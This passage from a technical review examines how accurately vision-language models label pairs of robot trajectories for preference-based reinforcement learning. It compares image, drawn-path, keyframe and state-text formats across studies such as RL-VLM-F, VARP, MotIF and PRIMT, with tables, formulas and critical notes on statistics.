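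The second image was better in half of the pairs. In the rest, the first was better or there was no difference. Chen and colleagues call these labels "pseudo" and do not explain how they decided which image was better, so the labels could come from a simulator or from their own opinion. They count an "unsure" reply as "not better". A model that always or never chooses the second image therefore scores 50%.

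This table gives their main accuracy figures for six of the models, in percent.

| Task | Gemini-2.0-Flash | GPT-4.1-nano | Phi-3.5-Vision | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 91 | 66 | 56 | 53 | 50 | 50 |
| Straighten Rope | 82 | 81 | 67 | 61 | 76 | 50 |
| Pass Water | 70 | 65 | 62 | 73 | 70 | 50 |
| Soccer | 87 | 60 | 52 | 65 | 55 | 50 |
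| Sweep Into | 87 | 81 | 69 | 79 | 52 | 50 |
| Drawer Open | 84 | 65 | 54 | 56 | 67 | 56 |
| Combat Spider (Minecraft) | 82 | 64 | 63 | 59 | 64 | 85 |
| Milk Cow (Minecraft) | 78 | 62 | 90 | 61 | 59 | 68 |
| Shear Sheep (Minecraft) | 80 | 66 | 90 | 62 | 72 | 66 |
| Hunt Cow (Minecraft) | 76 | 66 | 66 | 64 | 64 | 67 |

With 100 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences but not the larger ones. Gemini-2.0-Flash and GPT-4.1-nano are one point apart on Straighten Rope but 27 points apart on Soccer. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, scores close to chance on Soccer and Drawer Open but reaches 90% on two of the Minecraft tasks, ahead of Gemini.

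The scores of exactly 50% are suspicious. A model that guessed at random would get exactly 50 out of 100 right only about 8% of the time, yet DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny scored exactly 50% on five tasks and Google's Gemma 3 on seven. They probably gave the same answer to nearly every pair. The position bias in Müller and Kudenko's tests was a milder form of the same problem. If a model's answers don't depend on the pictures, comparing formats with it would show no difference, and readers might wrongly conclude that format doesn't matter.

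The prompt also affects these scores. Chen and colleagues tried up to five prompts per model, and their main figures mix results from different ones. Gemini reached 70% on all ten tasks only when results from different prompts were combined. When asked directly for a label, it scored 58% on Pass Water and 82% on Combat Spider. When asked to describe the images first, as in *RL-VLM-F*, it scored 70% and 62%. Choosing the better result for each task on the same 100 pairs also favours lucky scores, so the main figures are probably a little too high.

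Changing the prompt can affect a model's accuracy unpredictably, even when the images stay the same. Describing the images first raised GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy on Straighten Rope from 50% to 81% but lowered it on Soccer from 84% to 60%. Phi-3.5-Vision scored 90% on Milk Cow when asked whether the second image was better, yes or no, but 58% when asked to choose between the first, the second and "unsure". A study that reports a 10-point gain from a new image format would therefore need to show that the gain holds across different prompt wordings as well as different models.

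We can't tell from these figures how much Gemini improved between the two studies, because their methods differed. Wang and colleagues used scripted labels and reported undecided pairs separately, while Chen and colleagues balanced the pairs, mixed in ties and gave credit for "unsure" when the second image was not better. Both found that Gemini was right more often than wrong on the six shared tasks, although its 58% on Pass Water is within the margin of error of a coin toss.

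### Do the more accurate models train better policies?

Chen and colleagues also trained policies on labels from three of the models, keeping the rest of the training the same. The table gives each model's accuracy with the prompt used in training and the success rate of the policy trained on its labels, both in percent.

| Task | Gemini-2.0-Flash: accuracy, success | Phi-3.5-Vision: accuracy, success | MiniCPM-o 2.6: accuracy, success |
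|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 91, 100 | 50, 67 | 50, 100 |
| Straighten Rope | 82, 100 | 59, 100 | 60, 100 |
| Pass Water | 58, 100 | 50, 33 | 44, 67 |
| Soccer | 73, 100 | 52, 100 | 53, 100 |
| Sweep Into | 87, 100 | 69, 100 | 54, 100 |
| Drawer Open | 84, 100 | 54, 100 | 60, 100 |
| Combat Spider | 82, 85 | 63, 83 | 53, 52 |
| Milk Cow | 78, 95 | 90, 81 | 72, 43 |
| Shear Sheep | 80, 70 | 90, 53 | 72, 33 |
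| Hunt Cow | 76, 52 | 66, 37 | 53, 19 |

Chen and colleagues describe the results as broadly consistent with label accuracy. That is fair for the Minecraft tasks as a group, where policies trained on Gemini's labels did best and those trained on MiniCPM's did worst. On Milk Cow and Shear Sheep, however, Phi's labels were more accurate than Gemini's but led to less successful policies, although Phi's results varied widely between runs.

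On the robot tasks, label accuracy predicts very little about how well the trained policy performs. Labels that were right 52% to 54% of the time trained policies that always succeeded at Soccer, Sweep Into and Drawer Open. This is partly because the measure of success is lenient. The researchers ran each setup three times, picked the best saved version of the policy from each run and tested it on five attempts. By this measure, policies trained on CLIP scores also succeeded every time on Straighten Rope and Soccer, whereas in the 2024 study CLIP solved only Cart Pole. A measure that puts most methods at 100% can't show whether one set of labels is better than another.

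The training method may also have made up for bad labels. VLM-AR3L learns one reward model that scores single images, as *RL-VLM-F* does, and a second that compares the current image with one from 16 steps earlier. The second model gives a reward only if it picks the same image in either order, which removes much of the harm from a bias toward the second image. Removing this check noticeably lowered performance.

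The second reward model also addresses a limit of single images that better VLMs would not remove. In a toy environment called RingWorld, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop. Every position is ahead of one neighbour and behind the other, so no score for single positions can rise all the way round. Training on such scores failed, but training on comparisons between earlier and later positions worked. A robot stirring a pot or wiping a table in circles would present a similar problem.

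### Labels for a robot that cannot practise freely

The methods above train the policy through practice, which is slow and risky on a real robot. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts *RL-VLM-F* to existing recordings. A VLM compares pairs of images from the recordings, and a reward model learns from the resulting labels and scores every recorded step. The policy then learns from the scored recordings without new practice.

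The simulation experiments reused Gemini-1.0-Pro labels from the earlier study. The informative test used recordings of a robot acting at random, because the policy had no good behaviour to copy. The experiments compared the VLM-trained reward with the simulator's reward and with a control that gave every step the same reward. Higher is better for both returns.

| Task, random recordings | VLM labels | Simulator's reward | Same reward for every step |
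|---|---|---|---|
| Open Drawer, success | 91% | 99% | 19% |
| Soccer, success | 23% | 30% | 11% |
| Cart Pole, return | −213 | −94 | −2,538 |
| Straighten Rope, return | 16.7 | 20.9 | 8.7 |

The VLM's labels gave most of the benefit of the true reward on all four tasks. With recordings of an expert, the constant reward did about as well as the true one, so success there is almost no evidence of the labels' quality.

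The researchers then randomly flipped some of the scripted labels. On Open Drawer with random recordings, success was 99% with a quarter of the labels flipped, 51% with half and 0% with three quarters. This method has no separate reward for success like the one that kept Müller and Kudenko's policies from failing, so the robot learned the wrong thing when most labels were wrong. The recordings also matter, since the policy trained on expert recordings still opened the drawer 92% of the time with three quarters of the labels flipped.

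Labels that are flipped half the time contain no information, yet the policy trained with them still opened the drawer in 51% of its attempts. A success rate of 50% on this task therefore isn't evidence that the labels were good.

The real-world task was to pull one sleeve of a garment up to a person's shoulder. The team had 485 recorded attempts, including some failures, from an earlier study with people, and asked GPT-4o to compare 4,000 pairs of images from these recordings. The reward model and policy used 3D point clouds of the arm and garment because the exact state of a crumpled sleeve is hard to measure.

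They tested the policy on a manikin and on a robot arm standing in for a human limb, with three garments and five attempts per garment on each. They compared it with DP3, a method that imitates the recordings directly. On the manikin, both methods covered about 90% of the arm. On the robot arm, which was shaped and posed less like the arms in the recordings, the VLM-trained policy covered 83% and DP3 covered 32%. DP3 tended to keep moving straight ahead and get the sleeve stuck on the forearm.

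This is good evidence that labels from image pairs can train a useful policy on a real robot. It is weaker evidence about the labels themselves, because DP3 uses an entirely different training method. The constant-reward control from the simulations would have shown how much of the improvement came from GPT-4o's answers, but the researchers report only the comparison with DP3 and give no label accuracy for this task.

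They do describe the VLM's mistakes. From some camera angles, it missed that the robot was holding the garment and treated the person as already dressed. It couldn't judge progress reliably early in an attempt, because the cloth had moved too little. It once reported a hanger that wasn't there. It was also inconsistent on images taken moments apart, so the team compared only images separated by a minimum number of steps. That makes the labels more reliable but gives the reward model no direct comparisons between neighbouring moments.

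### More capable models and more images per query

Little has been published on how accurately the newest large models label image pairs. Müller and Kudenko (2026) reported some accuracies close to chance, but they chose their model because it was small and cheap to run. Other researchers have rerun the *RL-VLM-F* method with GPT-5-mini, as a baseline for models that judge whole videos.

Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, used GPT-5.6 Luna to test whether a VLM should still compare images two at a time. Preference learning settled on pairs partly because people find it tiring to rank many similar pictures, but a VLM can rank several in one query. The researchers had the model rank three, four or five images at a time by progress on three Meta-World tasks, and compared the resulting policies with ones trained on pairs. The model judged some of the pairs with the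 two-step query from 2024 and others with a single direct query.

To learn from a ranking, they used the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best image, then the best of those left, and so on. For three images with reward scores R_A, R_B and R_C:

P(A ≻ B ≻ C) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B) + exp(R_C)] × exp(R_B) / [exp(R_B) + exp(R_C)]

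If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, the two factors are 0.67 and 0.73, and this ranking has a probability of 0.49, compared with 0.17 if all six orders were equally likely. With two images, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking of five images implies ten pairwise comparisons, so each query can supply far more information if the VLM can still tell the images apart. The researchers drew the images at random from everything the robot had done, so a longer list is more likely to include two that look almost the same.

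The best Plackett-Luce setup reached a mean final success rate of 86% and matched the study's upper-bound baseline on Drawer Open. On two of the three tasks, a policy trained on rankings had the highest mean success of any trained on preferences. Katkuri and colleagues call the rankings competitive with pairs, and a stronger claim would be hard to support. They tried three list sizes, so taking the best one for each task gives rankings more chances to score highest. Policy success also doesn't measure how many of GPT-5.6 Luna's rankings were correct, and Chen and colleagues' results give good reason not to infer one from the other.

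## Drawing the robot's path on the final image

A single image can show that a drawer is open, but not whether the robot reached it smoothly or swept across half the table first. In VARP, Singh and colleagues draw the gripper's path on the last camera frame, so the judge still gets one image per trajectory. They report that this made GPT-4o's labels about 15 to 20% more accurate on Meta-World tasks and that the policies trained with VARP were much more successful. The accuracy figure comes from a fairly direct comparison of final images with and without the path, but the labels were scored against the simulator's reward, not people's judgments. The policy improvement is harder to attribute to the drawing because VARP also changes how the reward model learns.

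Before VARP, *RT-Trajectory* (2023) used a line drawn on the robot's first camera image to steer the policy. A person can draw this line, or software can produce it from a video of a human hand, from code that a language model writes, or with an image generator. VARP instead draws the line after the robot has moved, to show a judge where it went.

### From gripper positions to a line

The simulator records the gripper's position in three dimensions at every step. To turn a position into a pixel, the system needs the camera's location, orientation and focal length. The standard calculation first expresses the gripper's position relative to the camera, as X metres to the right of its line of sight, Y metres below it and Z metres in front. It then divides by the distance:

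u = u₀ + f × X/Z

v = v₀ + f × Y/Z

Here u and v are the pixel's column and row, u₀ and v₀ are the column and row of the image's centre, and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose the image is 640 pixels wide and 480 high, and f is 500. A gripper 20 cm to the right, 10 cm down and 1 metre away appears at column 320 + 100 = 420 and row 240 + 50 = 290. Repeating this for every step and joining the points gives the line, which Singh and colleagues shade from yellow to dark to show time. They sometimes add coloured circles at the start and end.

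Dividing by Z discards the depth, so a gripper 22 cm to the right, 11 cm down and 1.1 metres away appears at the same pixel as one at the first position. If the drawer handle is at the first position, the gripper at the second has missed it by about 10 cm, yet the line drawn on the image passes through the handle.

Following the gripper's pixels from frame to frame would not require camera measurements, but Singh and colleagues warn that it can produce inaccurate lines. With projection on a real robot, an error in the measured camera position would shift the whole line.

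A robot might open a drawer in two ways. In the first attempt, the gripper moves straight to the handle and pulls. In the second, it swings wide, passes close to a glass, overshoots the handle, and comes back before pulling. Both attempts end with the drawer open by the same amount and the gripper on the handle, so the final images are identical. A judge that sees only those images can either call the pair undecided or guess. If the paths are drawn on the images, the first shows a short line and the second shows a long loop past the glass.

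The drawing still leaves out some details of the motion. If the robot stops for a second, the line has the same shape, with at most a small jump in shade at that point. If the gripper goes back and forth over the same spot, later parts of the line cover earlier ones.

### GPT-4o's labels with and without the line

Singh and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the Meta-World tasks Drawer Open, Soccer and Sweep Into. GPT-4o compared pairs of final images with and without the robot's path drawn on them, using the two-step query from *RL-VLM-F* in both cases. The reference labels came from each task's built-in reward, and the researchers dropped pairs that GPT-4o left undecided.

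Drawing the robot's path on the final image raised accuracy from 68% to 84% for pairs with nearly identical end states, a gain of 16 percentage points that halved the error rate. The "15–20%" in the paper's abstract must also mean percentage points, because the relative increase is about 24%. The abstract and closing summary present the gain as a general result, but the results section reports both figures for near-identical end states, where a final image alone should do worst.

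The paper has charts for each task but doesn't give separate percentage gains for Drawer Open, Soccer or Sweep Into. The charts sort the pairs into ten groups by the difference between the two trajectories' rewards. The text says the lines reduced errors in every group and helped most when the rewards were similar, but the chart's caption says they helped mainly when the rewards differed more. Without numbers, a reader can't easily tell which account is right.

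The paper also doesn't give the number of pairs. With 100 pairs per format, a 16-point gap would have a 95% interval of about 4 to 28 points. With fewer than about 50 pairs, the interval would include zero, unless both formats used the same pairs and the researchers compared them pair by pair.

Dropping undecided pairs could matter more here than usual, since GPT-4o is most likely to be unsure when the end states look alike. If the lines led it to leave more of the hard pairs undecided, its accuracy could rise without it labelling any more pairs correctly. It is at least as plausible that the lines led it to leave fewer of them undecided, because a visible route gives the judge a reason to choose. Singh and colleagues don't report how many pairs GPT-4o left undecided in either format.

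The reference that judges are scored against also gives the lines an advantage. The built-in reward adds up a score over the whole trajectory, so a robot that reaches the handle sooner usually earns more. A judge that sees only the final images could correctly say that both drawers are equally open and still be marked wrong because one robot took longer. In the *RL-VLM-F* tests, by contrast, Wang and colleagues sorted pairs by the task progress visible in the images. This doesn't make the VARP comparison unfair, since the line is supposed to add the route, but the 16 points depend on a reference that takes the route into account.

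Singh and colleagues say that both people and VLMs struggle to compare similar final states, but they didn't test people on either format, so we don't know whether people would agree with the labels. Their one worked example suggests why such a test would be useful. They showed GPT-4o two pictures of a drawer task. From the plain images, it chose A, citing subtle differences in the arm's position that hinted at a "slightly more efficient linear pull". A still image doesn't show movement, so GPT-4o was guessing. With the paths drawn, it chose B because B's path was "cleaner and more linear".

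The second explanation at least refers to something in the picture. In both cases, though, GPT-4o preferred the robot it thought had moved in a straighter line. This preference makes sense for opening a drawer on an empty table, but people sometimes want a robot to take a detour. If GPT-4o favours straight lines wherever it sees them, drawing the path could cause systematic errors on tasks where the shortest route is unsafe or rude. The three Meta-World tasks can't be used to test this because they have no glass to knock over or person to avoid.

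### Why the policy results don't isolate the drawing

Policies trained with VARP succeeded in about 70 to 80% of attempts on all three tasks, compared with less than 50% for two standard approaches. One used GPT-4o's preferences between plain images, as in *RL-VLM-F*, and the other used GPT-4o's score for each image from 0 to 1. Singh and colleagues also trained policies on scripted labels as an upper bound, and VARP closed much of the gap between the standard approaches and that bound.

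VARP, however, adds a second term to the penalty that trains the reward model:

penalty = L_VLM + λ × E[−R(τ)]

L_VLM is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty for disagreeing with the VLM's labels. R(τ) is the total learned reward for a trajectory τ from the current policy, and E is the average over these trajectories. λ sets the weight of the second term. Training lowers the total loss, so the second term pushes the reward model to score the current policy's behaviour higher.

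Singh and colleagues added the term to keep the reward model in step with the policy as it improves and to stop the model from rewarding behaviour that doesn't work. The formula doesn't obviously achieve the second aim, because nothing in it measures whether a trajectory succeeded. It raises the scores of all the current policy's attempts, including failed ones, and only L_VLM counteracts this. The term works by changing how the reward model is trained, and the images stay the same.

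The term also helps when there are no pictures to judge. Singh and colleagues tested it with scripted labels on the three Meta-World tasks and on two simulated walking and running tasks, Walker and Cheetah. It made learning more stable and raised total reward per episode on Walker and Cheetah by 20 to 30%. The term alone can therefore produce a gain about as large as the full VARP system's gain of about 27% on the Meta-World tasks, at least on other tasks and with error-free labels.

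| Labels | Without the extra term | With the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain final images | Below 50% success | Not tested |
| GPT-4o, path drawn on final images | Not tested | About 70–80% success |
| Scripted, no VLM | Tested | Tested, with better results than without the term |

Either of the two missing combinations would help separate the effects. For example, setting λ to zero and keeping the drawn paths would show how the drawing affects a policy. The researchers report neither run, so the rise in success can't be credited to the input format. The drawing may well have contributed, since it improved the labels, but label accuracy has predicted policy success poorly in other experiments on the same kind of task.

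The episode rewards are also hard to interpret. The paper defines episode reward as the sum of the *learned* reward, and each method learns its own reward function, so a higher total could just mean that the function gives larger values. That definition may be a wording error. Success rates are easier to compare because they use a fixed test of whether the robot completed the task, though the paper doesn't report how many training runs they average over.

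### Training a model to read the path

About six months before VARP, *MotIF* (2024) used drawn paths to check whether a robot had moved in the way someone asked. The right way to move can depend on details that a final image doesn't show. A robot carrying an empty cup past a laptop should take the shortest route, but if the cup is full of water, the robot should go around the laptop.

The researchers collected 653 demonstrations by people and 369 by a remotely controlled robot. The tasks included stirring, shaking a drink, brushing hair and driving around obstacles. Human annotators watched the videos and described each motion in a fixed vocabulary, for example "move downward, while making horizontal oscillations". The judge received a picture, the task and a motion description, and had to answer 1 if the description fitted and 0 if it didn't. The test therefore measures whether the judge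 agrees with people's descriptions of a motion, not which motion people prefer.

The path is drawn slightly differently from VARP's. An annotator marks a point on the gripper or the object, and the system tracks that point through the video instead of projecting 3D positions onto the image. The line runs from white to green and ends in a red dot. Adding the path also adds a few sentences to the prompt to explain these colours to the model.

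For the main comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of LLaVA-1.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on each picture format. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task. They also fine-tuned VideoLLaMA2, a video model of the same size. They trained each model on all the human demonstrations and 100 robot ones, then tested it on 134 other robot recordings. Every recording came with one correct description and ten wrong ones.

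With so many wrong descriptions, plain accuracy would mislead, since a model that always answered 0 would be right 91% of the time. The researchers used these measures instead:

- Precision is the share of accepted descriptions that are correct.
- Recall is the share of correct descriptions that the model accepts.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

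A later version of *MotIF* has the fullest results, in percent.

| What the model saw | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last frame | 97 | 60 | 74 |
| Last frame with the paths of all tracked points | 97 | 68 | 80 |
| Four stills in one picture | 94 | 76 | 84 |
| Last frame with one path | 95 | 89 | 92 |
| Eight video frames | 88 | 81 | 85 |
| Eight video frames with one path | 91 | 89 | 90 |

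Nearly all the improvement from adding the path is in recall. Out of 134 correct descriptions, the model accepted about 80 when it saw only the last frame and about 119 when it also saw the path. The researchers think that, without the path, the model often rejected correct descriptions because it lacked evidence for them. They attribute the weaker results of the other two picture formats to small stills and lines that covered important parts of the scene.

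The high precision with only the last frame suggests that the wrong descriptions were easy to reject. For each recording, they were the ten descriptions least similar in meaning to the correct one. A judge that sees a picture of a robot with a spoon in a bowl can reject many of those without knowing the route. Preference judges often have to tell two similar routes apart, which would be harder, and the advantage of drawing the path could be larger or smaller there.

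The video results help separate the effect of drawing the path from the effect of the number of frames. With the same model and the same eight frames, drawing the path raised F1 from 85 to 90. The final frame with the path drawn on it did about as well as the video with the path, and cost much less to process. But these two formats were tested with different models, so the comparison can't show that one marked frame is generally as good as video.

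### How stable is the advantage?

With 134 recordings, the 18-point difference in F1 between the plain frame and the marked one looks convincing. The margin of error is about 8 points either way on a recall of 60% and about 5 on a recall of 89%. The true margins are somewhat wider because some tasks had two cameras and the researchers counted each view as a separate recording.

The earlier version of the paper found a much smaller difference. It reports these recall percentages for the test set and for a validation set of 129 robot recordings that were more like the training data.

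| What the model saw | Validation recall | Test recall |
|---|---|---|
| Last frame | 76 | 79 |
| Two stills | 81 | 86 |
| Four stills | 87 | 78 |
| Nine stills | 87 | 83 |
| Last frame with the paths of all tracked points | 88 | 74 |
| Last frame with one path | 82 | 89 |

On the test set, drawing the path raised recall by 10 points in this version and by 29 in the later one. Recall with the path is 89% in both, but recall with the plain frame fell from 79% to 60%. The later version doesn't explain the change. It averages five runs with some randomness in the model's answers, but those runs varied by less than a point, so that kind of randomness is unlikely to explain the 19-point fall.

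The ranking also differs on the validation set, where the single path came fourth for recall, behind four stills, nine stills and the paths of all tracked points. With only 129 recordings, chance could explain a gap of six points. The single path had the best recall on the test set, which contained new camera angles, motions, tasks and surroundings, so it may generalise better than the other formats. Still, the only result that holds across both versions and both sets is that a path is better than the last frame alone, though how much better varies greatly.

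The advantage also depended on suitable training data. A model trained on drawn paths from the human demonstrations alone had a recall of 33% on the robot test. Adding 20 robot demonstrations raised recall to 83%. The model could handle "move to the right, following a concave curve" but often failed on unfamiliar, looser phrases such as "drawing an elegant curve".

Models without this training did poorly. GPT-4o accepted 57% of the correct descriptions on the test set, but only 21% of the descriptions it accepted were correct. If it had accepted descriptions at random, about 9% would have been correct. Gemini-1.5 Pro accepted 22% of the correct descriptions. It often replied that the answer could not be determined, so part of its low score may reflect caution.

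The researchers gave GPT-4o a video of a robot brushing hair, with the robot's path drawn on the video. The brush moved down once while swinging from side to side, but GPT-4o described several downward strokes. The researchers suspect that it relied on how people usually brush hair instead of the drawn line. GPT-4o is also the judge in VARP, where it apparently gained 16 points from drawn paths without any extra training. The two findings are compatible, because noticing which of two lines is straighter is easier than describing one line's shape. Still, the VARP result may not carry over to tasks with complicated movements.

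A small ranking test comes closer to preference labels. The researchers had models rank real robot trajectories by how well they fitted a description, then checked 45 pairs. The fine-tuned model ordered 82% of the pairs correctly, compared with 68% for Gemini-1.5 Pro, 65% for GPT-4o and 57% for GPT-4V. With only 45 pairs, the margin of error on each score is more than 10 points either way. The test had no plain-image condition, so it doesn't measure how much the path helped. The researchers left training a policy on the fine-tuned model's answers to future work.

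### Drawn paths in newer systems

Some later work tests drawings as part of a robot's controller. In *Action-Sketcher* (2026), a model draws points, arrows and boxes on the camera image before the robot acts. Removing these sketches lowered the success rate in simulation from 34.5% to 9.8%. The sketches help the robot decide what to do next, so the result doesn't show whether drawings make an AI judge agree more with people.

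*AntiGrounding* (2025) is more relevant because a VLM judges possible trajectories before a robot carries one out. Its latest version uses GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The researchers removed one part of the system at a time and ran 30 real-world trials per task for each variant. None of these tests removes the trajectories from the images, so they don't provide the comparison VARP made with GPT-4o.

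One comparison provides some evidence about the effect of missing depth. The full system succeeded in 63 to 83% of trials across four tasks, but success fell to between 30 and 43% when GPT-6 Astra judged everything from one fixed viewpoint. A second viewpoint can reveal that a gripper is behind a handle when the first makes them appear to touch. The single-view version also couldn't replace poor views or combine scores from several views, so depth may not explain the whole drop.

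The form of the question mattered about as much as the number of views. The full system has GPT-6 Astra rate each trajectory on four separate criteria. Asking for one overall score instead, with the same pictures, reduced success to between 30% and 53%.

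## State readings as text, keyframes as images, and both together

State text keeps the depth and timing that a drawn path loses, but it gives the judge no image. In PRIMT (2025), Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each pair of trajectories separately from state text and from keyframes, then combined the verdicts. Two systems from 2024 had already used state text alone, and their results help explain why a second format might be useful.

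### Asking a language model to read coordinates

*Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model* (Tu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o-mini to compare Meta-World trajectories written as numbers. Each query in its method, RL-SaLLM-F, lists the gripper and object positions at every step of two ten-step segments, followed by the target position. The model analyses how the segments differ, then judges which does better at the task or replies that it is unsure.

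One published query, about pressing a button, shows how hard coordinates can be to interpret. In trajectory A, the gripper starts 0.36 units from the button and ends 0.39 units away. In B, it starts 0.51 units away and ends 0.49 units away. GPT-4o-mini chose B, explaining that A's gripper stayed far from the button while B's came closer and lined up better with the target. A person might also choose B because its gripper moved in the right direction, but A's was nearer throughout. The prompt may have added to the confusion, since it gave the range of all coordinates as 0 to 1, and some of A's are negative.

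Tu and colleagues ask every question twice, swapping the order of the trajectories, and keep the label only if the model picks the same trajectory both times. In the example above, GPT-4o-mini picked B in both orders, so they kept the label. The check catches answers that depend on the order, but not mistakes that the model makes in both orders.

The table compares accuracy, measured against the simulator's reward, with and without this check. The middle estimate assumes the model would have been right on half of the pairs it discarded.

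| Task | Accuracy on kept pairs | Pairs discarded | Estimate with guesses on discarded pairs | Accuracy without the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button Press | 72.3% | 36.7% | 64.1% | 63.1% |
| Door Open | 65.2% | 37.9% | 59.4% | 60.1% |
| Door Unlock | 71.7% | 34.1% | 64.3% | 66.3% |
| Handle Pull | 67.7% | 37.4% | 61.1% | 61.1% |

The last two columns nearly match. The comparison is rough because each version trained its own policies and so labelled different pairs. Still, it suggests that the check mostly removes pairs that GPT-4o-mini labelled more or less at random. Removing them helps training, since the reward model learned less efficiently when the researchers kept those pairs as ties.

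Accuracy also rose with the same judge and format. On Button Press, it was 58.2% with a plain query and 64.8% with the order check. It reached 72.3% when the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write an improved version of the better trajectory, as ten new steps of coordinates that need not obey physics, and trained the reward model to prefer it. This led to a better policy and more varied robot behaviour, which made the pairs easier to tell apart. A change in the pairs alone can therefore raise accuracy by 7.5 points.

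The full method did about as well as scripted labels on several of the eight tasks, but the policies depended heavily on the invented trajectories. With the order check but without these trajectories, the robot never learned to press the button reliably. The method's success is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-4o-mini judges numbers.

Scoring against the simulator should also favour state text. The built-in reward is calculated from the robot's state, and the text gives the judge many of the same readings, which a person watching the robot wouldn't have. Even so, GPT-4o-mini matched the reward on only 65% to 72% of the pairs it kept. Tu and colleagues suggest that some of the errors arise because the reward always ranks one trajectory higher, even when the two are almost equally good.

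Tu and colleagues also ran the RL-VLM-F method on Drawer Open, with GPT-4o comparing single images, and it almost never opened the drawer. The gripper reached the handle but didn't pull. Their text method did much better, even with GPT-4o-mini. They warn that the comparison may be biased, and too much else differed for it to show that text is the better format. The text method also used the invented trajectories, and its reward model worked from state readings instead of images. Tu and colleagues also left the robot visible and started it from random positions. The original RL-VLM-F study, where the image method did open the drawer, used a transparent robot and a fixed start.

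### Code that does the arithmetic

A language model can write a program to score the numbers instead of reading them itself. In *PrefCLM*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) gave language models a description of the task and an outline of the simulator, and asked each for a program that scores a whole trajectory. The models never see an individual trajectory. For a simulated walking robot, their programs combine measures such as posture, speed, effort and smoothness, and each program weights them differently. A program can reliably calculate which of two distances is larger, but it measures only what the language model included in it.

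PrefCLM normally uses ten such programs, all written by GPT-4o, and combines their scores with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for pooling uncertain evidence. It first rescales each program's scores for A and B to add up to 1. The closer the two scores are, the more of that program's vote counts as undecided, up to 30%. A program that gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 puts 46% of its vote on A, 30% on B and 24% on undecided. To combine two programs, the method multiplies their shares, drops the combinations in which one votes for A and the other for B, and rescales the rest. Two programs with the shares above give 59% for A, 33% for B and 8% for undecided, so agreement makes the verdict more confident. This is reasonable if the programs err independently, but ten programs written by the same model probably share some mistakes.

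In an optional step, an expert labels 15 pairs, and the system keeps the programs whose labels are similar enough to the expert's. It measures this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. The paper codes labels as 0, 0.5 or 1, which makes the measure lenient. If the expert chose the trajectory coded 1 in half of the pairs, a program that always chose it would score about 0.7 and pass the threshold, which is 0.5 or 0.6 depending on the task. The paper also gives the measure a range of −1 to 1, so the software may code the labels differently.

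On most of six tasks, policies trained with PrefCLM did about as well as those trained on scripted labels, and they did better on Button Press and Door Unlock. Wang and colleagues argue that judges limited to images may struggle to assess smoothness and intent because they don't see the robot's actions. This is plausible, but the experiments compare PrefCLM with scripted labels and with programs from a single language model, not with a judge that sees images.

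They also had ten people try a robot arm that fed them with a spoon. Each person said how the arm should move, the language models revised their programs, and training continued. People were more satisfied with the results than with those from the single-model version. This is direct evidence of what people like in finished policies, but it doesn't measure how often the programs agreed with people about a pair.

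### Which stills PRIMT keeps

PRIMT uses state text much as Tu and colleagues do, and adds keyframes, which Wang and colleagues pick using three rules. All three rules use x_t, the list of state readings and commands at step t. Here ‖x‖ is the length of x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The thresholds below are for Meta-World.

- **Pauses.** The system keeps a frame when almost nothing changes from one step to the next, which means ‖x_{t+1} − x_t‖ is below 0.005. A gripper often stops like this just before it grasps something.
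- **Abrupt turns.** The system smooths the trajectory by averaging each step with the two before and the two after. It then keeps up to five frames where the real trajectory differs most from the smoothed one, if the difference is above 0.01.
- **Change points.** An algorithm divides the trajectory into phases, such as reaching and pulling, and keeps the frames where one phase gives way to the next. It looks for phases with little variation inside them but charges a penalty for each extra split, so it doesn't cut the trajectory into dozens of pieces.

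With the first and last frames added, this gives about 10 to 20 stills per Meta-World trajectory. These probably cover the important moments better than the same number of evenly spaced frames would, but Wang and colleagues don't compare the two. The rules also need the robot's state and commands, so the image half of PRIMT can't work from camera footage alone.

The judge may not understand a keyframe even when it shows the right moment. For example, the rule for pauses should pick out a hesitation, but a still of a stopped gripper looks much like a still of one passing through the same place.

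### How PRIMT combines two verdicts

For each format, GPT-4o analyses the two trajectories, gives a label, then checks its decision and states a confidence from 0 to 1. PRIMT repeats the query several times, shuffling the order of the trajectories, and takes the most common label. A judge that always favours the second trajectory would split its votes between the two, so shuffling reduces the effect of position bias without discarding the pair.

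The confidence for each format is

C = ½ × (average stated confidence of the answers that match the majority) + ½ × (share of answers that match the majority)

Suppose four of five answers favour A, with an average stated confidence of 0.9. Then C is 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85. The share of matching answers is useful because a model's stated confidence can be high even when its answer changes from one query to the next.

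PRIMT then applies these rules:

- If the two formats agree and at least one has high confidence, use their shared label.
- If they disagree, favour the keyframe label when its confidence is high and the trajectories look different.
- If they disagree, favour the text label when its confidence is high and the trajectories move differently.
- If both have low confidence, call the pair undecided.

The amounts by which trajectories "look different" and "move differently" come from these formulas:

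visual difference = ρ(W(f(K_A), f(K_B)))

temporal difference = ρ(|V_A − V_B|)

V = average over t of ‖x_{t+1} − 2x_t + x_{t−1}‖

K_A and K_B are the keyframes of the two trajectories. The image model CLIP, written f, turns each frame into a list of numbers, so a trajectory's frames become a cloud of points. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match the other. V measures how jerkily a trajectory moves. Positions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give V = 0 because the movement is steady, while 0, 1, 0 and 1 give V = 2. ρ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

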